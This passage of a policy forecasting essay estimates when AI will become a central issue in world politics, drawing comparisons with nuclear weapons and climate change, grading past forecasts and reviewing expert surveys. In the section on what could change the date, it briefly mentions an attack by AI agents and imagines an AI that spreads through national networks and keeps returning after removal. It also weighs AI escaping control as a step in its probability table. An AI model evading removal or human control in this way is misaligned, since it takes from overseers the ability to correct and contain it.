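| Cyberattacks | 1984 | 2013 | 2013 (United States and Russia) | 2001 (crime); none on attacks by states | 17; 42 so far |
| Climate change | 1965 | 1988 | Not applicable | 1992 (framework), 1997 (cuts) | 27, 32 |
| Advanced AI | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 (agreed) | None that limits frontier models | 5 so far |

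The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement, but AI has clearly moved through the early stages quickly. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* (2026) describes the July report from the UN's scientific panel as the first global, independent assessment of the technology. The report came five years after the British warning, while the UN's climate panel published its first assessment 25 years after Johnson's advisers wrote to him.

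There is less reason to expect the later stages, such as treaties, to come quickly. If AI followed the nuclear timetable from 2021, the first major treaty, equivalent to the nuclear test ban, would come in 2039 and one against proliferation in 2044. A binding limit on frontier models by 2030 would have to come twice as fast as the test ban did. That isn't impossible. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, and little more than two years later, in September 1987, governments agreed to cut the chemicals responsible. As with frontier models, only a few companies made those chemicals, but industry could expect to sell substitutes for them, whereas nobody has a substitute for more capable AI.

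However, an issue can become central long before countries sign a treaty on it. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States passed a law against sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Nuclear weapons thus passed the tests of priority and action 17 years before the test ban. Leaders paid attention to climate change and hacking long before making any comparable sacrifice, and most governments still give up little for either. AI has been on leaders' agendas for three years without a clear sacrifice. So far, it has been more like climate change and hacking than like the bomb, and the obvious difference is that everyone had seen what one bomb did to a city.

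Some features of AI should slow governments down further. Private companies own the best AI models and make money from them, whereas the atomic bomb belonged to governments from the start. *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) adds that climate policy has one overriding aim, lower emissions, while AI governance deals with several problems at once. A government may want cheaper access to AI for its companies, protection from hackers and an advantage over a rival, and these aims call for different policies.

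AI's pace, however, suggests a shorter time frame. It took 19 years for the number of nuclear powers to grow from one to five, while open-weight models follow the frontier within months. Governments that negotiated for 18 years would be discussing models that were long obsolete. This pace gives them a stronger reason to act early but less time to work out what to do.

### Why Kennedy's nuclear forecast failed

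It is easy to be too confident that a technology will spread rapidly. In 1960, presidential candidate John F. Kennedy warned that "10, 15, or 20 nations" would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). He blamed "new inventions", probably including the gas centrifuge, a cheaper way to enrich uranium. Only China had joined the four existing nuclear powers by then. Centrifuges did help Pakistan develop a bomb, but not until the 1980s.

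Kennedy made another forecast as president. *The President's News Conference* (1963) records him saying in March 1963 that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. In 1975 there were five declared nuclear powers. India had tested a device the year before, and Israel almost certainly had undeclared bombs. Nine states have nuclear weapons today.

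The second forecast was conditional. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, so he said that the number would grow "unless we are successful", and he largely got what he wanted. By that September, he told reporters, more than 90 governments had signed the treaty. A test ban alone would hardly have stopped a determined state, since a simple bomb can work without a test. But many states that could have built a bomb decided not to. Sweden and Switzerland seriously studied the idea and dropped it. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less need for a bomb, and the 1968 treaty made it safer for a country to go without one if its neighbours did the same.

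Kennedy was therefore wrong about the number of nuclear powers, but anyone who took his warning to mean that nuclear proliferation would be a central issue was right. States worried so much about proliferation that they prevented most of it. AI proliferation could likewise become a central issue and still fall short of what people now fear, if governments stopped the most dangerous models from spreading.

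The spread of AI faces weaker restraints, though. Nuclear weapons bring in no revenue, so even governments that could build them had good reasons to hesitate, whereas a company can win customers by publishing a model. Forecasts of nuclear spread failed mainly because forecasters assumed that states would build weapons if they could. In AI, several companies have already chosen to publish open-weight models.

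### How earlier predictions about AI turned out

Several predictions about AI's place in world politics are precise enough to check. In *AI Nationalism* (2018), Ian Hogarth, a British investor who later chaired the British government's AI safety institute, expected governments to compete for control of AI companies, talent and chips. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued in *The AI power paradox* (2023) that technology companies would hold power that had belonged to states. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) restates the main predictions of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) and grades them against evidence from the middle of 2026. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which China and an American company race towards superintelligence.

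| Forecast | Checkable claim | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hogarth, 2018 | AI policy will become "the single most important area of government policy" | Has not happened; he gave no date |
| Hogarth, 2018 | Governments will act more often to block foreign takeovers and investment in AI | Right |
| Hogarth, 2018 | "antitrust action against Google and Amazon will not materialise" | Wrong |
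| Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023 | For a few years AI's path will be "largely determined by the decisions of a handful of private businesses" | Mostly right |
| Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023 | Open versions of large models will appear "just two or three years after" the originals | Wrong; the lag is months |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024, as the scorecard words it | The US government launches "a formal AGI project by 27/28" | Open |
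| Aschenbrenner, 2024, as the scorecard words it | "Open source fades" | Wrong |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | In 2026 China gathers its new chips in one zone with "10% of the world's AI-relevant compute" | Right about the amount, apparently wrong about the zone |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | In 2027 "China steals the model weights" | Open |

Hogarth correctly predicted which tools governments would use. Britain gave ministers the power to block takeovers in AI and 16 other sensitive fields from January 2022, and the United States has banned some American investment in Chinese AI since January 2025. He also identified chips as the weakest point in China's strategy four years before Washington restricted their sale. In a recent example, Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia in late November after Washington tightened its rules, according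 to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily digest of news reports.

Washington brought antitrust suits against Google in 2020 and Amazon in 2023, although he had predicted that it would protect them because it needed strong companies against China. Rivalry with China was important, but it did not override an ordinary domestic concern about monopoly, which is roughly what the test of priority required.

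Bremmer and Suleyman made the best political forecast of the group by expecting governments to lag. Companies still decide what to train and mostly what to release. The main exceptions are recent, such as the temporary block on exporting Claude Mythos. Bremmer and Suleyman also expected Washington and Beijing to concentrate on speeding up AI because each feared the other more than it feared the technology. That still describes most of what both governments do, despite the incident channel.

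Aschenbrenner's government project could still happen before the end of 2028. The nearest thing so far is the Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025, but its purpose is to apply AI to science, and private companies still build the frontier models. The scorecard's verdict on open-source models would be reopened only if their lag grew beyond 18 months for two generations in a row. One reader correctly objected that the very best models remain private. But Aschenbrenner wanted to lock up model weights and research secrets to deny them to rivals, and this only delays rivals if they can download something similar a few months later.

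It is hard to check whether China has a zone like the one in *AI 2027*, since Beijing might hide it. China does have about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, but rival companies own it and still compete. Smuggling has also added to China's supply of chips, as it does in the scenario. *The Wire* cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips had turned up in at least two Chinese data centres linked to Megaspeed, which the United States has blacklisted.

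*AI 2027* was closer on technology. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared progress on various measures with their scenario's predictions. In February they put real progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised that to about 75%. But in November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it.

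Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. A surprise that big is a good reason to revise a forecast, but it also shows that such forecasts deserve little confidence, especially since the new one depends heavily on METR's uncertain estimate for a single company.

Other forecasters have also mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions by several groups with 18 months of results. AI experts expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, expected even slower progress. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. OpenAI published an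 AI's solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output and employment.

So people have tended to underestimate the technology and overestimate how strongly governments would react to it. The sample is small, and the claims that are easiest to check may not be the most important ones. Even specialists who forecast AI every year do only moderately well. The annual State of AI Report, which Hogarth co-wrote in its early years, has graded 69 of its own predictions, most of them for the following 12 months, and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. A forecast about politics four years ahead deserves less confidence than that record might suggest, because it has to be right about the timing of both the technology and the reaction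 to it.

### What experts now expect

Surveys of experts disagree about how urgent AI is, partly because the organisers asked different questions. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), experts judged how severe risks would be by 2028 and by 2036. The United Nations asked people in government, business, civil society and its own organisations about 28 global risks. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) presents a yearly survey for the insurer AXA about emerging risks.

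| Survey | Published | Sample | Rank of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 14 January 2026 | Over 1,300 experts | 30th over two years, 5th over ten |
| United Nations | 15 September 2026 | 1,300 people in 155 countries | 24th of 28 for how well prepared international institutions are |
| Ipsos and AXA, experts | 15 October 2026 | Thousands, together with the public | 1st, up from 4th in 2025 |
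| Ipsos and AXA, public | 15 October 2026 | Thousands, together with experts | 2nd, up from 7th in 2025 |

The two-year and ten-year ranks in the first row matter most for the forecast's date. At the start of 2026, experts expected AI to do serious harm eventually but saw little danger of it by 2028. No other risk rose as much between the two horizons, according to the World Economic Forum. The longer-term concern isn't entirely new, since harm from new technology in general ranked eighth on the ten-year list in 2022, according to the Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026).

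By October AXA's experts ranked AI above climate change and geopolitical instability. Mythos, the attack on Hugging Face and the release of GLM-5.3 all came between the two surveys. Those events may explain part of the difference, but AXA surveyed different people and asked about "emerging" risks, a word that favours new technologies. The forum usually publishes its report in January, so the 2027 edition should give a fairer comparison. If experts still rank AI around 30th among risks over the next two years, that would count against the forecast.

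Respondents in both autumn surveys thought governments were unprepared. Among AXA's experts who rank AI as a top risk, only 9% think public authorities are ready for it, and in Europe only 3% do. In the UN survey, respondents thought international institutions were less prepared for only four of the 28 risks than for AI. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) names two of these four as a breakdown of cybersecurity and a disaster caused by geo-engineering (deliberate large-scale changes to the climate). But worry does not necessarily lead to action, since the UN respondents called inaction on climate change the most important risk.

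Concern has also grown among people close to AI. In September the Clark Center Forum, which surveys economists, noted in *AI Risks* (2026) that AI risk seemed to have "gone mainstream" after current and former Anthropic employees spoke of a real chance of human extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

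Public forecasting questions are mostly about when AGI will arrive. The scorecard cites the forecasting website Metaculus, where in February 2026 about 2,000 people together put the chance at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033. A straight line between those figures gives about 31% by 2030. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, gave about 28%. Both estimates predate METR's findings, and the forecasters may define AGI differently. The estimates are also of little use for predicting politics, because governments could panic before AGI arrives or stay calm after it does. It would be more useful to forecast whether the United States will ease its export controls by 2030 in return for limits on Chinese models, or whether any government will publicly threaten a rival's data centre.

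### What could change the date

A major attack that depended on AI would probably do the most to make proliferation a central issue sooner. It would have to kill many people or shut down something essential, and investigators would have to show that the attackers could not have managed without AI. The South Korean bank attacks met neither condition. If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to disable American hospitals, Washington would make urgent demands of Beijing. It might do so through sanctions rather than negotiations, but either would put proliferation at the centre of relations between the two countries.

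The equivalent for the strongest claim would be a visible loss of control over AI. The attack by OpenAI's agents gave leaders something to discuss in September, but it was over before most people had heard of it. Leaders would find it much harder to move on if an AI spread through several countries' networks and kept returning after engineers removed it. Even then, governments might draw the wrong lesson. If Beijing believed an American agency had released the AI on purpose, it would have a reason to speed up its own work.

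Stalled progress would delay what the two stronger claims predict but would do much less to undermine the weakest. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a March 2025 workshop held by a Canadian think tank and the Canadian government for about 30 officials, researchers and people from industry. The participants considered paths to 2030 that ranged from a standstill to AI beyond all human ability. They thought a standstill unlikely, and pointed out that even then existing AI would go on changing economies for years as people put it to use. They suggested that a huge cyber incident or another global catastrophe could cause a standstill. If AI was behind the incident, the politics of AI might become more urgent even as progress stopped.

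War could also make some of the claims more likely and others less. In the UN survey, 36% of respondents expected a large-scale war within a year and 76% within seven years. Hogarth observed in 2018 that the British government was too distracted by leaving the European Union to think hard about AI, and a war would distract leaders far more. But armies at war would want drones and targeting software, so AI in general could become more important while talks on restraining it stopped. A war over Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips, would slow AI development everywhere and make the supply of computing power a reason for fighting.

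Respondents to the UN survey also saw a global financial crisis as more imminent than they had in 2024. A crash would make it harder for companies to borrow for data centres, which could postpone superintelligence by years. Governments might then have to decide whether to rescue AI companies, and the debate would be about jobs and debts.

New leaders could bring the date forward or push it back. Guterres's term as UN Secretary-General ends this month, and China's Communist Party is due to hold its next congress in 2027. The most important change will come in January 2029, when a new American president takes office. Washington's approach to AI safety reversed between Biden and Trump and could reverse again. But a president who wanted international limits would have only two years before the end of 2030, and would need at least some of that time to appoint officials and persuade Congress.

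### A worked example

If loss of control becomes a central issue, then AI in general is one too, so the strongest claim cannot be more probable than the weakest. A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how large the gap might be.

Suppose AI keeps improving quickly in 600 of 1,000 possible futures up to 2030 and slows down in the other 400. AI in general becomes central if states keep giving up other interests for chips, computing power or access to models. If this happens in 85% of the fast futures and half of the slow ones, AI becomes central in 510 + 200 = 710 futures, or 71%.

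The strongest claim has to pass more steps, and each percentage below applies only to the futures that remain after the step before it.

| Step | Share that passes | Futures left |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps improving quickly | 60% | 600 |
| American and Chinese leaders come to believe that AI could soon escape control or give a rival lasting dominance | 50% | 300 |
| They give up something important because of this belief | 40% | 120 |
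| Their concern survives a new leader or a crisis elsewhere | 70% | 84 |

Suppose also that in ten of the slow futures, an accident with existing AI frightens governments enough to have the same effect. The total is then 94 futures, or about 9%.

Multiplying probabilities in this way can make almost anything look unlikely, because an author can always add another step. When doing this, people can also easily forget that the steps depend on one another. Leaders who believed that AI was about to escape control would be much more willing to make sacrifices than leaders are today, so 40% may be too low for that step.

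A visible loss of control would change the middle of the table most. If it raised the share of leaders who believe in the danger to 90%, and the share of those believers who then make sacrifices to 70%, the number of fast futures that meet the strongest claim would rise from 84 to about 265. Adding the ten slow futures would bring the claim's probability to about 27%, roughly three times as high as before but still far below the weakest claim's.

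The calculation cannot show whether AI proliferation or loss of control is more likely to become a central issue, because neither outcome implies the other. Proliferation could more easily become one before 2030, because a government can act against it without believing that superintelligence is possible.
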